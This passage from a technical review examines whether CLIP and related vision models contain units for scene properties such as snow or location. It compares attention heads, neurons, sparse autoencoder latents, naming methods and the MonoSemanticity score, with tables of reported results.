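| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
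| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

For CLIP, this removed much more of the background's influence than the hand-picked heads did in a model of the same size. The accuracy gap between backgrounds shrank from 41.3 to 6.8 points for waterbirds and from 41.4 to 11.3 for landbirds. Accuracy on birds in their usual setting fell by 9 to 11 points, though the average over the four groups still rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a classifier that ignores the background can't use it as a clue in ordinary pictures. The ten components may also have encoded something about the birds,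 and these accuracies don't show how much of the drop is due to each cause.

DINO, like DINOv2, learns without captions, so components associated with location are not unique to image-text training. But Waterbirds contains only land and water backgrounds, and three of the seven words that define location are sea, beach and marsh, so the result is good evidence about land versus water but much weaker evidence about kitchens, night or snow.

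Balasubramanian and colleagues advise against giving each component a fixed role. In their tests, a large share of DeiT's components could retrieve pictures of forests and beaches. They found that a component may encode several properties and that it may take several components to encode one property.

### Why a location head is not a scene neuron

The activation a(o, s) of a scene neuron for snow is one number that is high for snow and near zero for other settings. A head outputs a vector, which has no single value that could be high for snow. The head for kinds of place tells places apart, and can contribute quite different vectors for a park and a subway station. The vector's length could serve as a single number, but it might be large for any recognisable place.

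Ablating the whole head removes its information about parks, homes and subway stations together, so the Waterbirds gains cannot show whether water had its own direction inside the head. The gains would look the same if the head only encoded how open or wooded the view is.

The dot product c · t of a head's contribution c with the text embedding t of "snow" would be a closer candidate for a snow neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues similarly retrieved the images with the largest dot products for a head's top descriptions. The images matched the text in most cases, but a list of top images doesn't test object invariance. Balasubramanian and colleagues list as an open question whether particular directions within a component correspond to particular properties.

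Location heads can also depend on objects. For one picture, the strongest direction in a geographic head corresponded to a description of a photo from Paris, and the patches that contributed to it showed the Eiffel Tower. The tower is sensible evidence for Paris, but a head like this would probably stop responding to the city if someone cropped the tower out.

### Neurons for seasons, weather and regions

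Each neuron produces a single number. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of individual neurons in CLIP, published soon after the model's release. It covered models with a ResNet image encoder, an older convolutional design. Its best-known example is a neuron that responds to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and written text. This neuron is in the final layer of the ResNet-50 4x model, according to Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation*.

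*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes neurons for weather and seasons and analyses a family of neurons for geographical regions. It reports that even simple neurons respond to several kinds of input. The neuron for yellow, for instance, responds to the colour and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

This breadth is a problem for a scene neuron. If a winter neuron works like the yellow one, it will respond to the word "winter" on a sign even when the picture doesn't show winter. The neurons also respond, though more weakly, to things associated with their main subject. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*, a newsletter issue on the study, quotes the example of a morning neuron that responds to images of breakfast. That neuron could presumably also respond to a plate of eggs photographed in the evening.

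Each example has one theme, but the theme covers objects, words and surroundings together. The examples are monosemantic by a loose standard, but they would likely fail a test of object invariance. The study did not run such a test with matched foregrounds and backgrounds.

Goh and colleagues also credit Cammarata, who worked on the study, with observing that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activations, and that negative values before the ReLU are often interpretable, even though the ReLU sets them to zero.

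### What a neuron adds to the embedding

The MLPs of a vision transformer have almost no direct effect on the embedding, as the ablations above showed. It would be wrong to conclude that their neurons are unimportant, because later attention heads can pick up what a neuron writes and pass it on. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this route. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to a token, and a later head multiplies that by its own matrix and attention weight. The second-order effect on the embedding is then

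φ(I) = Σ α_i a_i P W w

where a_i is the neuron's activation on token i and the sum runs over tokens and over all heads in later layers. Because each head has a different W and the attention weights depend on the image, φ could point in many directions.

In ViT-B/32 it mostly stays close to one. In the same experiments, only neurons in fairly late MLP layers had much of an effect, and each neuron mattered for less than 2% of images. A neuron for snow could fit this description, but one for daylight or the outdoors would have to be active far more often.

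A single neuron's direction can have several meanings. When each direction was written as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, the texts for one neuron often named several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Such a neuron pushes the embedding towards both concepts, whichever one is in the picture. This suggests that CLIP has polysemantic neurons, though ships and cars could also be counted as one concept, vehicles.

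ResNet-based CLIP looks more mixed. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied the last-layer neurons of RN50x16 and the 48 attention heads that follow. ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9% when each neuron was allowed only one direction, and to 70.0% when each was allowed four.

They then split every neuron by head. Each neuron-head pair contributes a number times a fixed row of weights, so its contribution has a single direction, and the pairs reproduce the full 70.7%. The pairs are often more specific than their neurons. For example, neuron 624 contributes most on pictures of butterflies, while its pair with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. Some pairs still respond to unrelated images. None of their examples is a scene property, but the same split could in principle separate a neuron's response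 to snow from its response to skis.

### The dispute over raw neurons

Most of this work assumed that raw neurons are often polysemantic. The late-2026 challenge to that assumption relies partly on counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. When an MLP neuron's activation is negative, it pushes the residual stream along −w instead of w, which can represent an unrelated concept. Counted this way, the polysemantic first coordinate in the toy example is two monosemantic units, one for snow and one for kitchens.

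Cammarata counts each neuron's poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were hard to explain. A neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs in total, so the figure for whole neurons would be lower. Cammarata also warns that the number depends on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks broader when weak activations are included.

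Tigges and colleagues studied another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had a single role or one dominant role, and some were genuinely polysemantic. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied neurons by their outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks mixed if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This result covers only what a neuron adds in each case. A scene neuron must also respond to the right pictures, and a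 neuron that adds a single concept may not.

Critics have so far tested only part of the argument. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the claim by Tigges and colleagues that few neurons matter at a time. Across 23 language models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number, which rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next. Some of the disagreement is over definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 position paper, lists several criteria in current use, including coherent inputs and a single causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another.

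These percentages come from language models, and there is reason to doubt that they carry over to CLIP. The gated neurons in these language models can be strongly negative, whereas CLIP's vision transformers use a simpler activation function that never falls below about −0.17, which leaves their neurons little negative range to interpret separately. The most direct evidence on CLIP's MLP neurons is still the finding of several concepts per neuron in ViT-B/32.

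CLIP neurons that an audit found to be clean in Cammarata's sense might still not be scene neurons. Cammarata explains most apparent mixing as a neuron expanding to detect related things, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He traces this idea to the 2021 study of CLIP. A snow neuron that expanded in the same way might come to respond to skis, sleds and huskies. Cammarata would count these as extensions of one main function, but the neuron would still be active for a husky on a lawn.

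## How sparse dictionaries extract and name scene latents

Whether a sparse dictionary has a latent for snow depends on how researchers enforce sparsity, how many latents they allow, which images they train on and which CLIP vector they decompose. Naming the latents is a separate step, and it can give the same name to a snow latent and to one that responds only to huskies in snow.

### L1, TopK and BatchTopK

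The L1 penalty in the standard loss grows with the size of each activation, so it pulls every activation below the value that would give the best reconstruction. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that this shrinkage can hide subtle concepts. These may include the background when it contributes little to the embedding, as in a close-up of a dog with some snow at the edge.

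TopK SAEs keep only the K largest activations for each image and train on reconstruction error alone. Every image therefore gets the same number of latents, whether it shows a shoe on a white sheet or a crowded street market. In the market photograph, latents for objects can take all K places and leave none for a weaker "rain" latent. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 1,000 images and K = 32, it keeps the 32,000 largest activations, so the market can have 60 latents and the shoe ten. This should help with weak scene latents in busy pictures, although a weak activation can also be dropped because those in other images are stronger.

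In the toy case of the husky in snow, the L1 penalty favoured one combined latent over separate snow and dog latents. TopK with K = 2 favours neither option, because both reconstruct the vector exactly, but with K = 1 only the combined latent does. A small K therefore makes conjunction units more likely.

Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that tightly constrained SAEs pack complex features into single latents. In SAEs for the final embedding of ViT-L/14, they looked for unusually strong activations, above 15, on ImageNet validation images. With K = 32 there were 113, and only 5% came from a latent they could match to a single word. With K = 256 there were 12, and 67% came from such a latent. This is only a hint, because the counts are small and a latent can fail to match a word for other reasons.

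### Matryoshka dictionaries

The same team designed a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested dolls, to avoid committing to one K. It computes a vector's activations once, keeps the 64 largest and reconstructs the vector from them. It then does the same with 128, 256 and so on, up to the full dictionary of 6,144. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σ α_i ‖v − v̂_i‖²

Here v̂_i is the reconstruction from the k_i largest activations. The weights α_i are equal in one version and larger for smaller k_i in another. After training, the SAE uses every positive activation.

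Because the 64 strongest latents must reconstruct the vector as well as they can, they should represent coarse content, with weaker latents adding detail. A pine forest in January might ideally activate a strong "winter" latent and weaker ones for snow on branches. Zaigrajew and colleagues report, as evidence of a hierarchy, that the reconstruction keeps improving as the SAE adds latents in order of strength. But strong latents can account for most of a vector without being general in meaning. Another Matryoshka design pushes latents more directly to be general by nesting the dictionary itself, so that the first few hundred latents have to reconstruct every vector without the others.

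On ImageNet images, the version that favours small k left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2% for TopK with K = 64. But about 17% of its latents, or roughly 1,050, were active on an average image. That exceeds the 768 coordinates of the embedding they reconstruct, so the list of active latents is much too long to be a readable description. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute low activations to reconstruction rather than meaning, so a weakly active snow latent is poor evidence that the image contains snow.

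### Dictionary width and object-centred training images

A wider dictionary has more room for scene properties, but also for combinations of objects and scenes. A husky-in-snow latent reduces the L1 penalty only when a husky appears in snow, so a narrow dictionary will include it only if that combination is common, while a wide one can include rarer combinations too. The general snow latent may remain for other pictures, but it will then be inactive on photographs of huskies in snow, so it will no longer detect every snowy scene.

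The training images determine which combinations of object and setting are common. Joseph and colleagues trained the CLIP SAEs in their open-source Prisma toolkit on ImageNet, whose thousand classes are mostly objects, with a few places such as seashore and alp. Other settings appear mainly behind the objects that belong there, such as snow behind sled dogs and snowmobiles, or water behind boats and fish. Training on these images strongly favors latents that combine object and setting, and does little to produce latents for settings that are rare in them, such as an office at night.

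This argument is based on the loss, and the available measurements neither confirm nor refute it. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP's vectors with the reconstructions of a Prisma SAE and repeated the zero-shot tests. Accuracy on the SUN scene benchmark fell from 67.8% to 66.0%, which is similar to the drop on ImageNet (68.8% to 67.5%) and smaller than the drop on flowers (73.3% to 69.5%). Training on ImageNet had therefore not erased scenes from the reconstruction. But a set of combined latents could preserve the same information, so accuracy can't show whether the latents are combined.

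Zaigrajew and colleagues used CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images that is less object-centred than ImageNet. COCO is another option. Objects and settings are still correlated in both, since people tend to photograph some objects in particular settings, such as huskies in snow.

### Final embedding, CLS token or patch tokens

The final embedding is the most convenient vector to decompose for naming latents because it lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. However, decomposing it gives only one set of activations per image, which doesn't show which parts of the image activated a latent.

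An SAE for patch tokens, such as PatchSAE (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), gives each latent a separate activation at every patch, so its activity can be mapped across the image. Background patches in late layers remain a difficulty because they may hold information about the whole image. Comparing directions in the residual stream with words also requires projecting them into the text space. That projection belongs to the last layer, so it is less accurate for earlier layers.

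To get one number per image from patch tokens, researchers have to pool the activations, and the pooling method matters for scenes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) averages over all patches of ViT-B/32. Suppose a snow latent has an activation of 2 on every snowy patch and 0 elsewhere. If snow covers 40 of the 49 patches behind a small husky, the average is 1.63. If a bus fills most of the frame and leaves ten snowy patches, the average is 0.41. The average depends heavily on the object, even though the latent responds identically to each patch of snow. Taking the maximum over patches would give 2 in both cases, but a single mistaken patch could then make an image look snowy.

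An SAE can decompose the CLS token in any layer without pooling across patches. However, the token already reflects how much attention each patch received, so a large object may weaken the signal for a background property such as snow there too.

### SpLiCE: a dictionary made of words

SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings) does not learn a dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues instead took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. Each column of their dictionary C is the text embedding of one entry. For a given image embedding v, the method looks for the shortest list of entries that reproduces its direction:

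minimise ‖w‖₀ subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(v, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

The weights w set how much of each dictionary entry to use, and ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Minimising this number directly would be too slow, so the method uses an L1 penalty instead. Image and text embeddings occupy separate cones in CLIP's space, so the method first subtracts the average image embedding from v and the average text embedding from each dictionary entry.

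Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 dictionary entries per image. With that many, zero-shot accuracy stays close to CLIP's own, but the cosine similarity to the original embedding is much lower. They conclude that the entries capture the image's meaning but miss non-semantic content.

The dictionary weights cannot be negative because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. Even antonyms such as "day" and "night" are not opposite directions in CLIP, so a dictionary needs an entry for each. The dictionary also excludes any phrase whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its words' embeddings. This leaves phrases whose embeddings differ from the sum of their parts, and for scenes these might be a useful list of interactions to examine.

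Every unit in SpLiCE has a name from the start, and "snow" is the same direction in every image. But people chose that direction, so a nonzero weight for "snow" does not mean that CLIP has a separate snow unit. The weight can also vary with the object in the scene. If "snow", "winter" and "skiing" have similar embeddings, SpLiCE may give weight to "snow" for a mailbox in a snowy field and to "skiing" for a person in the same field.

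### Sparse CLIP: sparsity during training

Qin and colleagues changed CLIP's training instead of analysing a finished model. They made the last projection 72 times wider, so that ViT-L/14 embeddings have 55,296 coordinates, and put a ReLU after it. They kept CLIP's contrastive loss and added no decoder or reconstruction error.

Contrastive training with non-negative coordinates is enough to make the embedding sparse. To explain this, Qin and colleagues point to a mathematical equivalence between non-negative contrastive learning and non-negative matrix factorisation. When no coordinate can be negative, two embeddings are perpendicular only if they have no active coordinate in common. Intuitively, then, pushing mismatched images and captions apart during training favours embeddings that share few active coordinates.

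They trained two versions on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, with 0.66% and 0.47% of coordinates active on average. Average accuracy on six standard zero-shot benchmarks was 75.6% and 75.1%, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP they trained for comparison. On SUN it was 74.0% and 73.9%, against 74.2%, so sparsity barely reduced accuracy in scene recognition. The units were also somewhat more coherent than those of a Prisma SAE. Two images that activate the same unit had an average similarity of 0.559 in the sparser version and 0.519 in the SAE, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole.

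Retrieval results are less encouraging for backgrounds. Given a COCO caption, ordinary CLIP ranked the correct image first 45.5% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the first sparse version and 41.8% for the sparser one. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the dominant subject, while COCO captions usually mention several things. The SUN result fits this explanation, because in a scene benchmark the place is the subject. If they are right, a sparser model might drop background information such as snow behind a husky.

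Sparse CLIP is a different model from OpenAI's CLIP, and Qin and colleagues say that its features do not transfer directly to existing CLIP models. It is evidence that contrastive training can produce interpretable units, possibly including scene units, but it does not establish that OpenAI's CLIP contains them.

### Singular vectors of CLIP's weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid training a dictionary by reading directions from the weights of attention heads. Singular value decomposition writes a head's matrix W, which determines what the head copies between tokens, as a sum:

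W = Σ σ_j u_j v_jᵀ

The head reads the input along direction u_j and writes along v_j, with strength σ_j. Within a head, the u_j are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v_j. In ViT-L/14, each head has 64 such pairs, so the 64 heads in the last four layers have 4,096 in total. This is a finer division than whole heads, and it needs images only to compute an average embedding for centring.

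The method then describes each written direction with five phrases from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million concepts. Its algorithm, COMP, works as follows:

1. Pick the phrase whose embedding is closest to the direction.
2. Find the best non-negative weights for the phrases picked so far, and subtract their weighted sum from the direction. This leaves a residual r.
3. Score every remaining phrase g by r · g + λ × (the average similarity of g to the phrases already picked).
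4. Add the phrase with the highest score and return to step 2.

With λ = 0 the algorithm cares only about reconstruction. Gentile and colleagues use λ = 0.3, which favours phrases that belong together.

GPT-5-mini, a language model, rated the coherence of each set of phrases from 1 to 5. "Vintage toaster" and "hiking" would deserve a 1, and "cat" and "feline fur" a 5. Taking the most similar phrases gave the most coherent sets but reconstructed the directions poorly. Setting λ to zero gave better reconstructions but less coherent sets, and COMP fell in between. These ratings are a weak test of whether a direction has one meaning, because the algorithm selects phrases partly for their coherence, so a direction with several meanings can receive a coherent description that covers only part of it.

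For Waterbirds, GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each direction's set of phrases related to background or location, and the team removed every direction whose phrases scored at least 3. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Setting whole location heads to zero gave only 68.0%, but Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% with the same architecture by replacing the heads' contributions with their averages, so editing single directions may not work better than editing whole heads.

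A head can have at most 64 perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than 64 features in superposition, some singular vectors must mix them. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, because v and −v are equally valid if u changes sign too. Describing v with non-negative weights therefore leaves out whatever −v might represent.

### Scene latents reported so far

The published examples come from several kinds of unit, and few of them have had more than a qualitative check:

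| Scene property | Unit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land or water background | SAE latents in CLIP's residual stream (Joseph and colleagues) | Top-activating images |
| Lights in darkness | Matryoshka latent, final embedding of ViT-L/14 (Zaigrajew and colleagues) | Top-activating examples |
| Germany, Ireland | Matryoshka latents, same embedding (Zaigrajew and colleagues) | Top-activating examples; one retrieval test for Germany |
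| Britain | Output unit of the sparser ViT-L/14 Sparse CLIP (Qin and colleagues) | Top-activating words and images |
| Winter | Strongest singular vector, layer 22, head 7 of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (Gentile and colleagues) | Fitted phrases |
| Ocean beach, Southern California | Fourth singular vector, layer 21, head 11 of the same model (Gentile and colleagues) | Fitted phrases |
| Shop interiors | Third singular vector, layer 22, head 2 of the same model (Gentile and colleagues) | Fitted phrases and most similar images |

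The units discussed earlier include two related to time of day, an attention head with descriptions such as "city at night" and the morning neuron of ResNet-based CLIP, but neither is a sparse dictionary latent.

The singular vectors agree well with the earlier labels for whole heads from Gandelsman and colleagues, who found that the same three heads respond to seasons, geographic locations and kinds of place. Gandelsman and colleagues used activations on images, while Gentile and colleagues used weights, so the agreement is unlikely to come from the choice of images. However, both relied on CLIP's text encoder and would share its errors.

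Most of the evidence consists of top-activating images or words, which do not test object invariance, and some of these units seem to involve objects. The winter vector, for example, is a weighted sum of five phrases, of which the top three are "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", in that order. Winter clothing is an object, and people can wear it in a studio. The British unit responded to British-style houses earlier in training but later responded to currency and food as well as buildings, so it became less specific to surroundings.

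The test for Germany has a similar weakness. Zaigrajew and colleagues took a photograph of an Irish police vehicle, raised the activation of the "germany" latent from 0.3 to between 20 and 30, and searched for similar images. The closest match was still the original, but the second-closest changed from a British police vehicle to a German one. This is evidence that the latent's direction encodes something about Germany. But the country is recognisable from the vehicle itself, so the test doesn't show whether the direction encodes German surroundings.

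### Naming a latent by its direction

For a latent of the final embedding, the cheapest way to find a name is to compare its direction d with text embeddings. The name is the word t from a vocabulary with the highest cosine similarity:

name(d) = argmax_t cos(d, t)

This always returns a word, even when none fits. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore accept a name only under three conditions. The similarity must exceed 0.42, it must be more than twice that of the next best word, and a latent may keep only one word. For example, the similarity between latent 3552 and "smile" is 0.59. The table gives the number of latents that met all the conditions for three dictionary sizes:

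| SAE | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| TopK, K = 32 | 216 | 197 | 203 |
| TopK, K = 256 | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| Matryoshka, favouring small k | 140 | 132 | 121 |

Stronger sparsity gave more clearly named latents, but wider dictionaries did not. Even in the best of these SAEs, fewer than 4% of latents had a valid name. The TopK SAE with K = 32 had many clearly named latents, but its strongest activations came mostly from other latents.

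These counts probably underestimate the number of latents with one meaning. The vocabulary contains near-synonyms and translations, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A perfect snow latent with a similarity of 0.60 to "snow" and 0.50 to "snowy" would fail the second condition, because 0.60 is only 1.2 times 0.50. Latents for settings without a common one-word name, such as an empty car park at dusk, would also fail.

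The threshold of 0.42 is also arbitrary, because the similarities depend on whether one subtracts the SAE's offset from the text embeddings before comparing them. After subtraction, the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.20, so hardly any latent would have passed. More than 95% of words still had the same best-matching latent, which suggests the ranking is more reliable than the absolute values.

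Units in Sparse CLIP can be named more directly because they also respond to text. Qin and colleagues fed 98,619 words through the text encoder and named each unit after the words that activated it most. For most units, those words fitted the images that most strongly activated the unit.

### "Snow", "husky in snow" and counterexamples

In the toy case, the snow latent has direction (1, 0) and the husky-in-snow latent has direction (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45). If the vocabulary has only "snow" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), both latents get the name "snow". The combined latent's similarity with "snow" is 0.89, which is far above 0.42 but exactly twice its similarity with "dog", so the latent only just fails the second condition. It would pass with a slightly larger snow component.

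Naming by top-activating images has the same problem when every strongly snowy picture contains a husky, because the two latents then have the same top images. Both will get the same name, either "snow" or "husky in snow", depending on the vocabulary.

Bouanani and colleagues address this with counterexamples. For each top image of a unit, they find the most similar image, as judged by CLIP, on which the unit's activation is below its average. They then subtract what the two images share. With embeddings p for the top image and q for its counterexample, both of length one, the result is

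p′ = p − γ (p · q) q

With γ = 1, this removes the whole component of p along q. The method sums p′ over the top images, weighted by activation, and picks the label whose dot product with that sum is highest.

One example is a latent in layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/32. Nearly all the images that activate it most strongly show spiders, and other methods named it "spider" or "garden spider". The counterexamples showed spiders and insects without webs, and the new method named the latent "spider web". Generated images of spider webs activated it much more strongly than images of spiders.

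The check covered the 200 latents with the highest average activation in each of two SAEs for the same layer. It measured a latent's average activation on generated images of its label, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. Compared with an existing method without counterexamples, this percentage rose from 50.4% to 57.2% for a TopK SAE and from 29.0% to 34.7% for an SAE with the standard penalty. The gain may differ for rarer latents. An image generated from the prompt "snow" contains other things that the prompt didn't specify, so a high activation does not guarantee that the latent would respond to snow behind a bus.

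The scenery examples come from ResNet classifiers, not CLIP. One unit responds to natural scenes with several trees, and its counterexamples showed grass, mountains and snow. A vision-language model given both sets produced the label "natural forest setting". Images for that label activated the unit at 0.25 of its maximum, compared with 0.13 for "outdoor scene". Another unit's label changed from "resort area" to "thatch palm", since the unit turned out to respond to a plant common at resorts rather than to the scene.

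In the toy case, the snow latent and the husky-in-snow latent have the same top image, (0.89, 0.45). A good counterexample for the snow latent is a husky on a lawn, which is at (0, 1) if one ignores the lawn. Subtracting the shared part from the top image leaves (0.89, 0), which gives the correct name, "snow". The husky-in-snow latent is active only when both husky and snow are present, so its counterexample could be either the husky on the lawn or an empty snowfield at (1, 0). The husky on the lawn again gives the name "snow", while the snowfield leaves (0, 0.45) and gives the name "dog". Both names are wrong for this latent, and which one it gets depends on the images in the collection.

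Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that if a unit responds to a cat in a carton and all the counterexamples are cats, the method may call the unit "carton". Removing too much can also produce an odd label. They found an elephant latent whose counterexamples were other animals from the same habitat, and the method named it "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the name became "African elephant".

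An image of a bus in snow would distinguish the two latents, since it should activate only the snow latent. But the search for counterexamples to the snow latent would never include this image, because it selects only similar images with low activation.

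## Scores for monosemanticity and how they treat scene neurons

Naming a latent "snow" does not show that it has only one meaning. Researchers use numerical scores to compare thousands of latents at once. Except for language models' ratings of coherence, the scores used for CLIP measure how similar the images that activate a unit are. This works well for a koala latent, whose images all look alike. But a true snow unit is active on pictures of huskies, buses and mailboxes, which share little except the snow, so it can score lower than a unit that responds only to huskies in snow.

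### How the MonoSemanticity score works

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which applies to raw neurons and latents alike. It requires a large collection of images and an external encoder, a second image network that measures how similar two pictures are. The researchers used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with DINOv2 as the external encoder. They score a unit as follows:

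1. Embed every image with the external encoder and compute the cosine similarity s_nm for each pair of images n and m.
2. Record the unit's activation a_n on every image, and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1: ã_n = (a_n − min a) / (max a − min a).
3. Give each pair a relevance weight, r_nm = ã_n ã_m, which is high only if both images activate the unit strongly.
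4. Take the weighted average of the similarities:

MS = Σ r_nm s_nm / Σ r_nm

The sums run over all pairs of different images. A score of 1 means that the external encoder does not distinguish between the images that activate the unit. The weights remove the need to choose a fixed number of top images, which would suit some units better than others.

The preprint's formula divides by N(N − 1), where N is the number of images, instead of by the sum of the weights. With that formula, a latent that was fully active on 50 koala pictures and inactive on the other 49,950 could score at most 0.000001, yet the preprint reports scores of up to 1.00. The released code and the formula in the published version both divide by the sum of the weights, and the published version reports the same best scores as the preprint. The reported scores are therefore weighted averages, and the preprint's formula was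 probably a mistake.

### Width, sparsity and reconstruction

The best raw neuron scored 0.01 in every layer that the researchers tested, while the best latent of each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet, using the final embedding of ViT-L/14 and the CLS token after four of its layers. Some were ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and others were Matryoshka SAEs of the kind that nests the dictionary. For the Matryoshka SAEs of the final embedding, with K = 20, the scores were:

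| Latents | Best MS | Average MS | Lowest MS | Variance reconstructed (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 71.6% |
| 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 76.0% |
| 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

The smallest of these dictionaries has as many latents as the embedding has coordinates, and about 90% of its latents scored higher than the raw neurons, so the improvement does not depend on having more units. Widening the dictionary raised the best score, but the average score peaked at 3,072 latents and then fell. The number of latents above any given score still increased with width, because there were so many more latents.

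The average scores were much lower than the best scores. No CLIP dictionary averaged above 0.23 at K = 20. Averages were also lower in the middle of the network. With four latents per coordinate, the average was 0.05 after layer 11 and 0.23 after layer 22. This may be because middle layers represent simpler properties, such as colours and textures, that very different pictures can share.

Sparsity had a larger effect on the average:

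| K | Best MS | Average MS | Variance reconstructed (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

The preprint labels these dictionaries as 16 times as wide as the embedding, but the figures for K = 20 match those of the dictionary with 768 latents. The researchers chose K = 20 as a compromise, because at K = 1 the SAE loses more than two thirds of the variance.

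The average MS is highest at K = 1, which is a warning sign for scene neurons because a small K favours conjunction units, as in the toy case of the husky in snow. With only one active latent per image, the SAE does something close to sorting images into 768 groups of similar pictures.

### What 71 people judged

The researchers also compared MS with human judgement. They showed people two grids, each with the 16 ImageNet training images that most strongly activated one unit, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" On Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 71 people answered 1,000 such questions. Each question got three answers, and the researchers used the majority answer.

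In the published version, the majority chose the unit with the higher monosemanticity score (MS) 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The preprint's main text gives these figures as 79.0%, 55.7% and 93.5%, but the table in its appendix is consistent with the published ones.

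The overall agreement figure gives equal weight to all score differences between 0 and 0.9. Most latents in a real dictionary have scores that are much closer together, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs would be lower. Agreement was 66% for pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, so a small difference in MS is weak evidence that one latent is more coherent than another.

The study is good evidence that MS measures visual similarity, but participants judged only similarity, not whether a unit has a single meaning. Most people would probably say that 16 huskies in snow look more alike than 16 different objects in snow. This would count as agreement with MS, even though both grids could come from a unit with a single meaning. To test scene units, one could instead ask people whether all the pictures in a grid share a property and, if so, which one.

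### Why a snow unit scores below a husky-in-snow unit

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose that the external encoder gives two pictures a similarity of 0.3 if they share only snow, 0.8 if they share both snow and a husky, and 0 if they are unrelated. Each of three units is fully active on 20 images and inactive on all others:

| Unit | Images that activate it | MS |
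|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20 snowy pictures, each with a different object | 0.30 |
| Husky in snow | 20 huskies in snow | 0.80 |
| Two unrelated subjects | 10 huskies in snow and 10 espresso machines | 0.38 |

The snow unit is object-invariant and has one meaning, but it has the lowest score. The husky-in-snow unit scores far higher, and even the polysemantic unit scores higher. The polysemantic unit is active on 20 images, which form 190 pairs. In 90 of these pairs, both images show the same subject and have a similarity of 0.8, assuming that espresso machines resemble each other as much as the huskies do. The average is 0.8 × 90/190, or about 0.38.

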